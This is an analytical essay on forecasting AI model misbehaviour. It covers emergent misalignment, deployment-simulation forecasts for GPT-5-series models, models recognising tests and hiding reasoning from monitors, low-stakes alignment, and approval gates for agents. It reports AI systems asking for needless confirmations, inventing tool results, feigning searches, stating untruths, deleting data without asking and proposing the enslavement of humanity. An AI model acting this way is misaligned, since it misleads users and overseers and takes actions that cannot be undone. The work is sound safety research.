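Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write computer code with security holes, and published the results in *Nature* in January 2026. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, compared with 0% for the original model. The misaligned answers included violent advice and proposals that artificial intelligence should enslave humanity. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. It also appeared in other models, including one from Alibaba, according to an English summary from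 Nature Asia.

The 20% rate was measured on chosen questions, so it doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave with ordinary users. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate shifts substantially when different judges score the same answers or when the threshold changes, and that the usual measure doesn't separate misalignment from a general loss of ability. But the effect has held up across many models and fine-tuning methods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), for example, fine-tuning a 70-billion-weight Llama model on risky financial data raised its misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7%.

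A control experiment suggests that forecasting is even harder. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts that the original researchers also fine-tuned on the same insecure code presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared. A forecast based only on the amount of insecure code in the data would have been the same in both cases. Carbon dioxide doesn't pose this problem, because a tonne of it absorbs the same radiation whatever the reason for emitting it.

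The covariance formula would not have helped much if φ had been the rate of misaligned answers, because that rate started at zero. Other measurements might have helped. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits* identifies a small set of directions in the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) that relate to the persona it adopts. These directions exist before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on four unrelated kinds of harmful data involves the same ones. In these experiments, fine-tuning normally produced 27.7% misaligned answers, but 0.0% when the researchers removed those directions from the activations throughout the fine-tuning. When they added the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful data, the misalignment rate rose with the strength of the addition, up to 45.4%.

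So the original model already contained something that a developer could measure, even though its behaviour didn't show it. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They recorded the activations that test questions produced before fine-tuning, and from these they could predict alignment scores on the same questions afterwards. This resembles linear response, which also uses the undisturbed system to predict the effect of a change. But researchers already knew that this kind of fine-tuning was dangerous, whereas the original experiment was surprising because they hadn't expected to need to check.

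The rates above show that emergent misalignment is a broad change. They don't show that it is sudden, though it is often described that way, and its growth with dose looks gradual. A linear system can also respond broadly if one forcing affects many averages. For a model not yet trained, the main lesson is to measure responses well outside the subject of the new training data, including behaviours with a current rate of zero.

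### Tipping points

In other cases the response really is abrupt. The climate has tipping points, at which the feedbacks that hold a state in place give way to feedbacks that push it further off. A one-line equation shows how this defeats a linear forecast:

dx/dt = h + x − x³

With no forcing (h = 0), x settles at either −1 or +1, depending on where it starts. If it starts at −1 and h rises slowly, x at first increases by 0.5 per unit of h, so the linear forecast for h = 0.1 is −0.95, close to the true value of −0.946. At h = 0.38, the forecast is −0.81 but the true value is −0.63, and x is about ten times as sensitive to further forcing as it was at the start. At h = 0.39, the lower resting point no longer exists, and x jumps to 1.16. If h then returns to zero, x settles at +1.

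Both *Mathematical and Physical Ideas for Climate Science* (2013) and *Beyond Forcing Scenarios* (2019) point out that linear response coefficients diverge at a tipping point, so measuring this growing sensitivity could help to detect one. But the coefficient measured at h = 0 does not show that a jump is coming. Similarly, a developer who tests only small changes in training data, far from any threshold, would see no sign of one.

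Models can change suddenly during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes experiments in which models fine-tuned with a very small add-on to their weights learned the directions responsible for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. It also reports a finding by Arnold and Lörch (2025) that the behaviour changed well after a peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the data push the weights to change at each step. A developer could watch for that peak and test the model more often afterwards.

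This gives a warning during training but isn't much help before it. A change can be abrupt in time without being abrupt in the forcing. If every run passes through the same sudden transition and ends up in the same place, the finished model may still be easy to forecast. Forecasting is harder when a small difference in the data decides whether the transition happens at all, and the bracket-matching experiment comes closest to showing that.

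*Edge States* distinguishes tipping caused by the level of a forcing, by how quickly the forcing changes, and by random disturbances. Zhang and colleagues tested something loosely like the effect of speed. They tried different learning schedules on the same narrow fine-tuning data, hoping to find a solution that fitted the data equally well but stayed better aligned, and found no strong example. This is weak evidence that the speed of training doesn't matter much here, though a better schedule may exist. Random disturbances have a closer counterpart in AI, because training involves a good deal of chance.

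### Different models from the same recipe

Lorenz called a system transitive if it has a single long-run distribution, whatever its starting point, and intransitive if it has several. The equation above is intransitive at h = 0, because x stays at −1 or +1 forever. He also described almost intransitive systems, which have a single long-run distribution but can stay in one type of behaviour for so long that a record of ordinary length shows no other.

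The starting point in AI training is the random seed, which developers pick arbitrarily and which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. If runs that differ only in their seed end with the same dispositions, training is transitive in Lorenz's sense, and forecasters need to consider only the forcing, which here is the data and training method. If the runs end with different dispositions, several outcomes remain possible even when forecasters know the data and method perfectly.

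Models trained from different random seeds mostly end up similar. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs across five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found highly consistent training dynamics, with a few outliers. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested grammar across three seeds under more than 3,000 conditions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and the gap was at most 0.16 in 90% of conditions. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four runs of a 3-million-weight model and found similar susceptibilities, although nobody established what caused the remaining differences.

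Training runs can also share a pattern but differ in its size. In *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), all nine runs of a 160-million-weight model went through a stage of scoring below chance on a test involving repeated names. Their accuracy at the low point averaged 27.7%, but one run fell to 14.7% and another only to 36.3%. Someone who had seen a few of these runs could have confidently predicted a dip in the next one, but could have estimated its depth only roughly.

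The random seed used in training can affect some behaviours much more than others. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, with a different seed each time. All three versions always reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length stayed between 132 and 152 words. But the share of questions on which the model never gave its answer in the requested form ranged from 3% to 41%. A developer who trained once and got 3% might have credited the training recipe with a result that was largely luck. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) cites work showing that a model's overall harmfulness also shifts with the seed, even when the fine-tuning data are harmless.

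The bracket networks are the clearest case of several distinct outcomes. All of the networks trained on the original data had perfect training scores, but most had learned to count brackets and some had learned to check nesting. Their accuracy averaged 31% on the strings that reveal which rule a network learned, but few individual networks scored near that average. Before training, the most useful forecast would be the probability of each rule. After training, testing a network on a handful of those strings would show which rule it had learned, as long as somebody knew the alternatives.

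Larger language models may be closer to Lorenz's almost intransitive systems. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the relative entropy between the next-token predictions of models trained with different seeds. During training, the predictions first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and then, except in the smaller models, slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, so studies of small models may overstate how much seeds matter in large ones. However, the measure averages over all tokens, and convergence was slower for rare words than for common ones. Two models could agree almost perfectly by this measure and still behave differently in unusual situations.

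Separating the effect of a training recipe from the effect of the random seed requires an ensemble of runs, a method also used in climate science. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* estimates that confirming a difference of 6.3 percentage points between two recipes would take about 11 seeds for each, and a difference of 3.2 points about 40. These estimates are uncertain because three runs give only a rough idea of how much results vary between seeds (the estimated standard deviation was 4.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7). Developers can afford forty runs of a small model, but perhaps only one of the largest models. A forecast made before training one of those would therefore have to include a spread estimated from smaller models, which may not match the larger model's.

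## How well rates of misbehaviour are forecast before release

Forecasting a model's behaviour is easier after training, because the developer can run the finished model and count what it does, but the developer still doesn't know what people will ask of it after release. OpenAI assumes they will ask roughly what they asked the previous model. This method, called deployment simulation, is probably the closest thing yet to a climate forecast for an AI model. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what the company's models did in real use.

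(Forecasting from the training data alone is harder. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) takes on that problem for fine-tuning, by estimating beforehand how likely a dataset is to make a model choose misaligned answers more often on multiple-choice questions.)

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The method starts from conversations that real users had with the current model. The researchers pick user messages at random and cut each conversation off after that message. The model awaiting release then writes the next answer. An automated search looks through these answers for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet. Then a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, labels each answer for every behaviour on the list. The forecast for each behaviour is the share of answers with that label. The researchers freeze these forecasts before the release, then run the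 same grader on real conversations afterwards and compare the rates.

In the notation for behaviour rates, the forecast is

Σ D_old(x) p_new(x)

and the true rate after release is

Σ D_new(x) p_new(x)

The new elicitation probabilities come from the candidate model, but the prompts come from the old model's users and include the old model's earlier answers. The method therefore changes one forcing, the weights, but not another, the mix of users and tasks. It also regenerates only one answer, so it leaves out how the user would have replied. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

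The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the sample excluded business accounts and conversations with attached files. Eleven of the 20 behaviours on their list were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and most of the rest were kinds of deception.

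The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect and those for GPT-5.4 blind. It registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The paper mainly scores the April forecasts, which were blind but not strictly made before the release.

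Here are seven of the 20 behaviours, including some of the best and worst forecasts, in cases per 100,000 answers:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Complying with requests about violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
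| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Presenting as true what its own reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This first appeared with GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misalignment that Williams and colleagues knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. They report that their automated search, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found it before release. But the forecast of how often GPT-5.4 would do it was too low by a factor of 21.

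### Close on average

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company's account of its own study, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 per 100,000, that would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. Across 60 pairs of a behaviour and a model, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

The main comparison was with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts on which earlier models misbehaved. They cover only disallowed content. Thirteen of the rates they cover changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of the 13, and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where the tests recorded no failures by any model and so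 could not predict a direction. Excluding extremist content narrows the simulation's lead to 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. When smaller changes are included, the results are 20 of 27 for the simulation and 16 of 27 for the challenging prompts.

Hard prompts help show how a model fails under pressure, but they are not a sample of ordinary use. For example, OpenAI tested an August 2026 update to GPT-5.6 on long, deliberately difficult simulated conversations with users in distress. The share of acceptable answers about self-harm fell from 96.7% for the previous default model to 90.1% for the new one. In online experiments with the new model, however, the company saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm. It said it would investigate the disparity.

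### Harder to beat "no change"

Weather forecasters don't judge a forecast by its raw accuracy. In a dry month, someone who says every evening that tomorrow will be like today will usually be right. So they compare the forecast with a rule that takes no skill, such as persistence, which assumes no change from the latest observation, or the long-term average for the date:

skill = 1 − (error of the forecast) / (error of the simple rule)

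A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the rule scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

For GPT-5.4, persistence means reusing GPT-5.2's rates, which does almost as well as the simulation. Calculated from the published rates for the 20 behaviours, the median error is a factor of 1.53 for persistence and 1.47 for the simulation, and the correlations with the real rates are 0.87 and 0.88. These correlations are high in large part because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, a difference already present in GPT-5.2's rates.

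The simulation's skill is about −0.3 when measured by squared errors in the logarithms of the rates. It is negative only because of calculator hacking, one of the twenty behaviours. Without that behaviour the skill would be about 0.4, though it wouldn't be fair to drop a forecast's worst miss after the fact.

Williams and colleagues had committed in advance to another score, the negative log-likelihood per answer:

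−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real answers sampled and K is the number that showed the behaviour. The score is low when the forecast gave the observed count a high probability. Errors on common behaviours add a lot to the score. The simulation scored worse than persistence by a larger margin on untruths presented as fact, where it was off by a factor of 2.5, than on calculator hacking.

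On this score the simulation beat persistence for 11 of the 20 behaviours but was slightly worse on average. A result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three (p = 0.66), so the test did not support the preregistered claim that simulation beats persistence. An earlier analysis of the April forecasts was more favourable to the simulation (p = 0.20), but the team then found that it had recorded GPT-5.2's rate for untruths presented as fact as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. The simulation did beat rate estimates based on the challenging prompts (p = 0.047). The team doesn't count this as confirmation because it corrected an error in those estimates after seeing the outcomes.

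In the simulation's defence, persistence is hard to beat when little changes, and GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation came closer than persistence for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. It adds a fairly constant amount of error of its own, so it tends to do worse than persistence when rates barely change and better when they change more.

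This has some merit, since a developer mostly wants warning of changes. Persistence assumes that rates stay the same, so it could never have produced the near-exact forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results three times as often as GPT-5.2. But nobody knows before release which rates will change a lot. Selecting those behaviours afterwards favours the simulation, because persistence is bound to miss every one of them by a factor of at least 1.5. A fairer test would select the behaviours for which the simulation *predicted* a large change and check how often one followed.

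### Where the errors came from

To see why forecasts missed, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on prompts from its own users. With the right prompts, any remaining gap between the simulated and real rates comes from the simulation. For instance, a search tool might return different results than it would in ChatGPT. The original forecast used prompts from GPT-5.2's users, so the difference between the two runs shows the effect of the change in prompts.

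The largest errors came mostly from the simulation. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would still have been a factor of about 2.5. The main suspected cause was that the team generated answers with different software from that used to serve ChatGPT's users, a problem the team says it has since fixed. It is somewhat encouraging that the simulation was the main source of these errors, because engineers can improve a simulator but can't control what users type.

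Inaccurate simulation still causes errors, though. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own prompts, so none of the error could come from a change in prompts. The median error was again 1.5, and several gaps were too large to attribute to noise.

Rates of misbehaviour also depend on the prompts a model receives. When the team tracked GPT-5-series rates week by week, the rate of the median behaviour varied more within a single model's time in use than between one model and the next. The change of model mattered more only for the behaviours whose rates moved most. Some of the weekly variation may come from OpenAI's own adjustments, such as edits to the standing instructions, rather than from users. Either way, the rates changed while the weights stayed the same, and a forecast that gives one number per model will miss that change. The team suggests using only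 the most recent conversations, which would help with gradual drift but not with a new product that people use in new ways.

OpenAI has also begun to publish forecasts at release. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) estimated, for example, that about 56 in 100,000 of the model's answers would break the harassment rules before other safeguards applied, and warned of "sometimes significant biases" in such estimates. The company never properly scored these forecasts. By the GPT-5.6 card, it had changed the simulation so much that it judged a fair comparison infeasible.

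The GPT-5.6 card instead compared simulations of GPT-5.6 Sol (the largest model of that series) and GPT-5.5 on the same prompts. Errors common to both simulations largely cancel, as they do between climate runs at two carbon dioxide levels. The card forecast that concealed uncertainty would fall by 10% and false claims to have finished a task by about 30%. Both differences passed only a lenient statistical test, which about one comparison in ten would pass by chance, and OpenAI did not adjust for having run many comparisons.

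### Whether the model can tell

One weakness of conventional safety tests is that a model may recognise them. Williams and colleagues gave full transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or from a test. It classed 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% for conventional tests, which ranged from a school mathematics competition to scenarios built to provoke scheming. Obvious cues such as exam-style questions seemed to drive most of these judgements. In many of the real conversations mistaken for tests, users were trying out the model or asking for help with homework.

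That measures whether a model *can* tell when asked. The team also searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, for thoughts about how somebody would grade or monitor it, which OpenAI calls metagaming. These appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, but in 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the tests for cheating. The model explicitly reasoned that the conversation was an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 27% of the scheming tests.

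Oddly, real use scored slightly higher than the simulation on all three measures. In the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, one commenter attributed this to tool errors and unexpected file changes, which can make a model suspect it is being tested.

### Simulating agents without letting them loose

An agent's past work often can't be rerun exactly, and giving an unreleased model access to live systems could cause the accidents being forecast. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the tools' responses. For about 120,000 transcripts of OpenAI employees working with Codex, the company's coding agent, the simulator had access to the original transcript, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only connections to other services.

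The team checked the result by showing a judge model the real continuation and the simulated one and asking which was real. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with all of it. A rate of 50% would mean that the judge could not tell them apart. The rate has since fallen to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra, though those tests used a newer model as the judge.

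Real use has roughly confirmed one result from the internal simulations. In simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol took more "severity 3" actions than GPT-5.5. These are actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI saw increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model, although the card gives no figures for how closely the two increases matched. A persistence forecast, which assumes no change from the previous model, would have missed this.

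OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra drew 34 flags at severity 3 or above on 54,218 replayed tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance if the flags are roughly independent.

It is less clear whether Astra would behave the same way outside the simulation. Its chain of thought showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original transcripts. The original transcripts came from a mix of models, so they don't show how often Astra would suspect a test in real work. OpenAI puts more weight on the 42.6% from the judge. OpenAI also reports that Astra still had about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol on tasks where neither model mentioned a test. That check misses suspicions that a model doesn't write down, and according to the same card, Astra is less likely than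 Sol to put incriminating material in its chain of thought.

Conventional tests predict these rates even less well. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being under evaluation in 41% of its test runs at high reasoning effort and 51% at maximum effort. Given those rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

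### Public conversations as a stand-in

OpenAI supplied the models, the conversations and the graders for nearly all of these results. Outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same data because the conversations are private, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users agreed to publication. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, and their forecasts had a mean error of a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 using recent private data. They were right 64% of the time when predicting which of two models would misbehave more often, compared with 50% for guessing.

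*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended this to five OpenAI models. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with real rates, and 95% of them fell within a factor of about 11. Errors were far larger, by a factor of about 37, for behaviours tied to tools and long tasks, which old chat logs barely contain, so the forecasts had few relevant prompts to draw on.

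Sheahan and Carroll also replayed 10,000 WildChat conversations with 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge the answers. Anthropic's auditing tool Petri had also scored 11 of these models, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Petri uses invented scenarios meant to bring out serious misalignment, so the agreement might mean that behaviour in ordinary chats helps predict high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll also offer a more mundane explanation, that common failures such as making things up also drive Petri's overall score. They don't claim to know which explanation is right.

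### How rare is too rare

OpenAI says that its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit follows from the sample of about 200,000 real conversations for each of the three older models, in which a behaviour that rare would appear once on average and often not at all. GPT-5.2's rate for extremist content, 0.8 per 100,000, is above the limit but still amounts to only one or two cases, so a single mistake by the grader would change it a great deal.

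Behaviours that nobody has thought to list must be even more common to be detected. With about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, the team could rule out only new kinds of misalignment that occurred more than about once in 35,000 answers. Even that limit assumes that the search finds every kind that appears at least ten times.

A behaviour at the one-in-200,000 limit would occur about five times a day in a system that gives a million answers daily. Larger simulations lower the limit, but only in proportion to their size. For a failure that happens once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has less than a 10% chance of containing even one case. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, but they have not yet built this into their forecasts.

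## The case that predicting statistics is enough

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.4 would misstate tool results in about 200 of every 100,000 answers. The forecast did not identify those answers in advance, but for many purposes nobody needs that information. People who worry about a system may want to know how often it takes a certain kind of action, whether it will ever take one, or which action it will take now, but safety rarely depends on the last.

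Engineers at a chemical plant face the same three questions about relief valves, which let gas out before a tank bursts. In a hypothetical plant with 2,000 valves, each valve has a 1% chance of sticking in any year. Nobody can predict which valve will stick or when, but about 20 will stick each year, give or take four or five. The engineers can use that figure to decide how many spares to buy and how often to inspect. Where a burst tank would kill people, they fit a second valve. If the two stick independently, the chance that both stick in the same year is one in 10,000.

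Whether a tank will ever burst is a harder question. The chance of at least one event in n tries, each with probability p, is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A behaviour that occurs in one conversation in ten million will almost certainly occur somewhere in a hundred million conversations. So whether an event ever happens also depends on a rate, but often one too small to measure by counting. Anyone who thinks that measured rates are enough has to show that such rare actions can't do much damage.

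### From a rate to a total

The argument that they are enough has four premises:

1. The total harm that a system does is the sum of the harm from its separate decisions.
2. No single decision contributes much of that total.
3. People notice errors and correct them before they accumulate.
4. The conditions of use resemble the conditions of measurement.

If all four conditions hold, a developer can use the behaviour rates, the number of decisions and the typical harm from each kind of error to forecast the total harm.

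Suppose a system makes a million decisions, each of which fails independently with probability 1 in 1,000, and each failure costs 1 unit. The expected total is 1,000 units, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.999), or about 32. The total will be between 938 and 1,062 about 95% of the time, even though nobody knows which thousand or so decisions will fail. (Independence matters here, because failures with a shared cause arrive together and make the total much less certain.)

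Now suppose that each decision fails with probability one in a million, but a failure causes 1,000 units of harm. The expected total is still 1,000, but the standard deviation is now also about 1,000. There is a 37% chance of no harm and a 26% chance of at least 2,000 units. The premise that no decision contributes much rules this case out.

Even in the first case, the estimated rate introduces more error than chance does. OpenAI's simulated forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which would turn an expected 1,000 units into 1,500 or 667. Rates also drift from week to week while a model is in use, so the conditions of use only roughly match those in which the rate was measured. That rough match may be good enough when the harm is small and someone can respond to a bad week.

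### Christiano's low-stakes problem

*Low stakes alignment*, by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2021), explains when average performance is enough. Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. A long period is one much longer than developers take to collect new data and retrain the system. When stakes are high, a small number of worst-case actions also matter, according to *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025).

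Christiano does not assume that conditions stay the same. If users start asking new kinds of questions, the system may perform badly for a while, but its developers keep training it on the new decisions until it adapts. He does have to assume that the system cannot do anything irreversible in the meantime, and in particular that no AI system in the world can corrupt its own training quickly or seize control of resources from people.

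His formal version starts with U[t](y), the expected value of the future if the system outputs y at step t and then behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. Let y[t] be the actual output and y*[t] the aligned system's output. Outputting y[t] and then behaving well is the same as starting to behave well at step t + 1, so U[t](y[t]) equals U[t+1](y*[t+1]). When we add up the losses from all the steps, the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

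total loss = Σ (U[t](y*[t]) − U[t](y[t]))

The premise that total harm is a sum therefore needs almost no justification, because it follows from assigning each decision all its later consequences, assuming good behaviour afterwards. But the argument then depends more on the premise that no single decision does a large amount of harm. If one decision gives an attacker control of a company's servers, the sum is still correct, but that decision accounts for nearly all of it.

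Let ρ be the most that any one decision can cost, and let k be the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before retraining takes effect. Christiano's goal is a total loss, compared with an aligned system, of order

ρk√T

over T decisions. Suppose ρ is 1 unit and k is 1,000, and ignore the constant that "of order" leaves out. Over a million decisions the bound is a million units, which is no better than assuming that every decision goes as badly as possible. Over ten billion decisions it is 100 million units, or 1% of the worst case. The bound is therefore only useful when a deployment is long compared with the time developers need to respond.

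Nobody has proved that neural networks achieve this bound. The standard proofs require a convex loss, which is roughly bowl-shaped, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. Christiano expects something similar to hold anyway, because failing to find the best weights should worsen an aligned model's performance about as much as a misaligned one's. The argument also assumes that developers can calculate how bad the effects of each decision were. He acknowledges that they can't, because the effects may take years to appear, and he settles for a system that does as well as an aligned one by our best estimates.

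Christiano presented low-stakes settings as half of the alignment problem and catastrophes as the other half. He didn't claim that the real world is low-stakes. He also thought the low-stakes half was dangerous on its own, because even in a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days, things could still deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

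It seems premature to call the low-stakes problem solved. One commenter on Christiano's post later argued that existing techniques were good enough to do so, and saw support in the fact that more risk scenarios now involve abrupt, irreversible change. But training on new decisions helps only if someone can judge those decisions correctly, and *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports minimal progress on training models for tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

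The bound also compares the system with an aligned AI, and a system can fall short of that without causing a disaster. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) uses a separate baseline, below which performance counts as detrimental but isn't necessarily catastrophic. A company deciding whether to use a model would also want to know how the model compares with that baseline, since the company's alternative is probably its current staff and software.

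### Flattery, hiring and code

Flattery in chatbots fits most of the argument well. If a chatbot overpraises one business plan in fifty, each case usually does little harm, and there are enough cases to measure the rate precisely. The argument is weaker on correction, because people often enjoy praise and training on their ratings could make the flattery worse. Retraining more often would speed this up. To correct it, someone has to decide that flattery is an error and measure it by a method other than user ratings.

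Statistics are the best way to detect bias in how an AI system screens job applicants, because any single rejection may look reasonable. Suppose a system rejects 10% of the qualified applicants from one group and 13% from another. With 1,000 qualified applicants from each group, the standard error of the difference is 1.4 percentage points, so the three-point gap only suggests bias. With 10,000 from each, the standard error falls below half a point, and the same gap is clear evidence of bias.

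But an employer rarely finds out how well a rejected applicant would have done, so the errors go unnoticed unless someone looks for them. A rejection that barely affects the employer's total may also cost the applicant a year's income, so whether a decision is low-stakes depends on whose losses we count.

The stakes can also depend on who uses the output. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, gives the example of an AI summary of an incident report, which looks like a minor convenience until a supervisor uses it to decide whether to escalate a concern about someone's safety. The paper also warns that many "low-stakes" uses together may matter more than any single high-stakes one. This supports forecasting totals, because a review of only the most sensitive uses would miss the low-stakes ones.

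The harm from faulty code can grow even if the error rate stays the same. Suppose a company merges 1,000 AI-written changes a week, 2% of them contain a fault, and programmers take five weeks on average to find each one. The product then contains about 100 undiscovered faults at any time (20 new faults a week × 5 weeks). If the company merges five times as many changes, and its overworked programmers now take 20 weeks to find a fault, the number rises to 2,000, although the model's error rate is still 2%. A forecast of harm must therefore include the volume of work and the speed of correction as well as how often the model misbehaves.

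Faults can also combine. A missing password check may be harmless until another fault exposes the page it was meant to protect. A hundred faults form 4,950 pairs, and 2,000 faults form about two million. Christiano's accounting still works if we attribute the damage to whichever fault came second, but the damage attributed to each fault then depends on how many others are already there, so a small trial may underestimate the damage per fault in a large deployment.

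### Errors that nobody notices

A measured error rate only includes errors that the person or program doing the measuring can recognise. For example, a system might make 1,000 errors per million decisions, of which reviewers can recognise 900. If further training removes 90% of the recognisable errors and none of the others, the reviewers will count 90 errors and report a tenfold improvement. But 190 errors will remain, more than half of which the reviewers can't recognise.

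Bowkis and colleagues expect something like this when AI systems do safety research. Training a model to produce work that people approve of removes the mistakes people catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones they miss. This can happen even if the model isn't trying to deceive anyone. In most fields, later work eventually exposes such mistakes. Physicists once thought that light was carried by an ether, for example, until Michelson and Morley's experiments and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. But if the mistake is wrongly concluding that a powerful AI system is safe, its developers may release the system before anyone finds the error.

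Christiano's condition that people can retrain the system before anything irreversible happens depends partly on what they can detect, because they won't retrain to correct harm they haven't noticed. Undetected harm can therefore add up without limit, even if each step is low-stakes.

### Limiting what one action can do

In February 2026 an AI trading bot called Lobstar Wilde sent its entire holding of a cryptocurrency token to a stranger on social media. OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) values the tokens at $441,000 and reports that the bot had misunderstood a request for a small donation. Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values them at about $250,000, blames a software bug, and says the bot sent 1,000 times the intended amount. On either account, a long record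 of correct small payments would have been little help in predicting the loss. Nobody can reverse such a transfer, so retraining the bot would not recover the tokens.

*Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes how, when a chatbot gains tools, a misunderstanding that could have been corrected in conversation becomes an action that nobody can undo. The damage depends on the tools as well as the model. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* points out that the same agent poses different risks on a corporate laptop inside a company network than on a personal phone.

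Since the stakes depend on the setting, developers can try to lower them by design. If the wallet software had refused any transfer more than ten times the intended donation, one mistake could have cost at most about 1% of the holding. But the bot might have repeated the mistake a hundred times, so the owner would also need a limit on transfers per day. In Christiano's terms, the first limit lowers ρ and the second lowers k, provided someone checks every day.

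Another option is to require a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo, but this can require many approvals. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, replayed recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet through a gate that requires approval unless an action only reads information or someone can restore the earlier state exactly. In 1,209 harmless runs with 8,761 tool calls, the gate would have required approval 1,904 times, or for more than one in five calls. Only 119 of those runs succeeded without needing any approval. The gate would also have required approval before the harmful action in all 29 attacks where the researchers could identify one. A simpler rule that required almost as many approvals would have done so in 18.

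These are replays, so they don't show how people would respond when asked to approve something. Someone who gets 1,904 requests about harmless work may start approving them without reading them.

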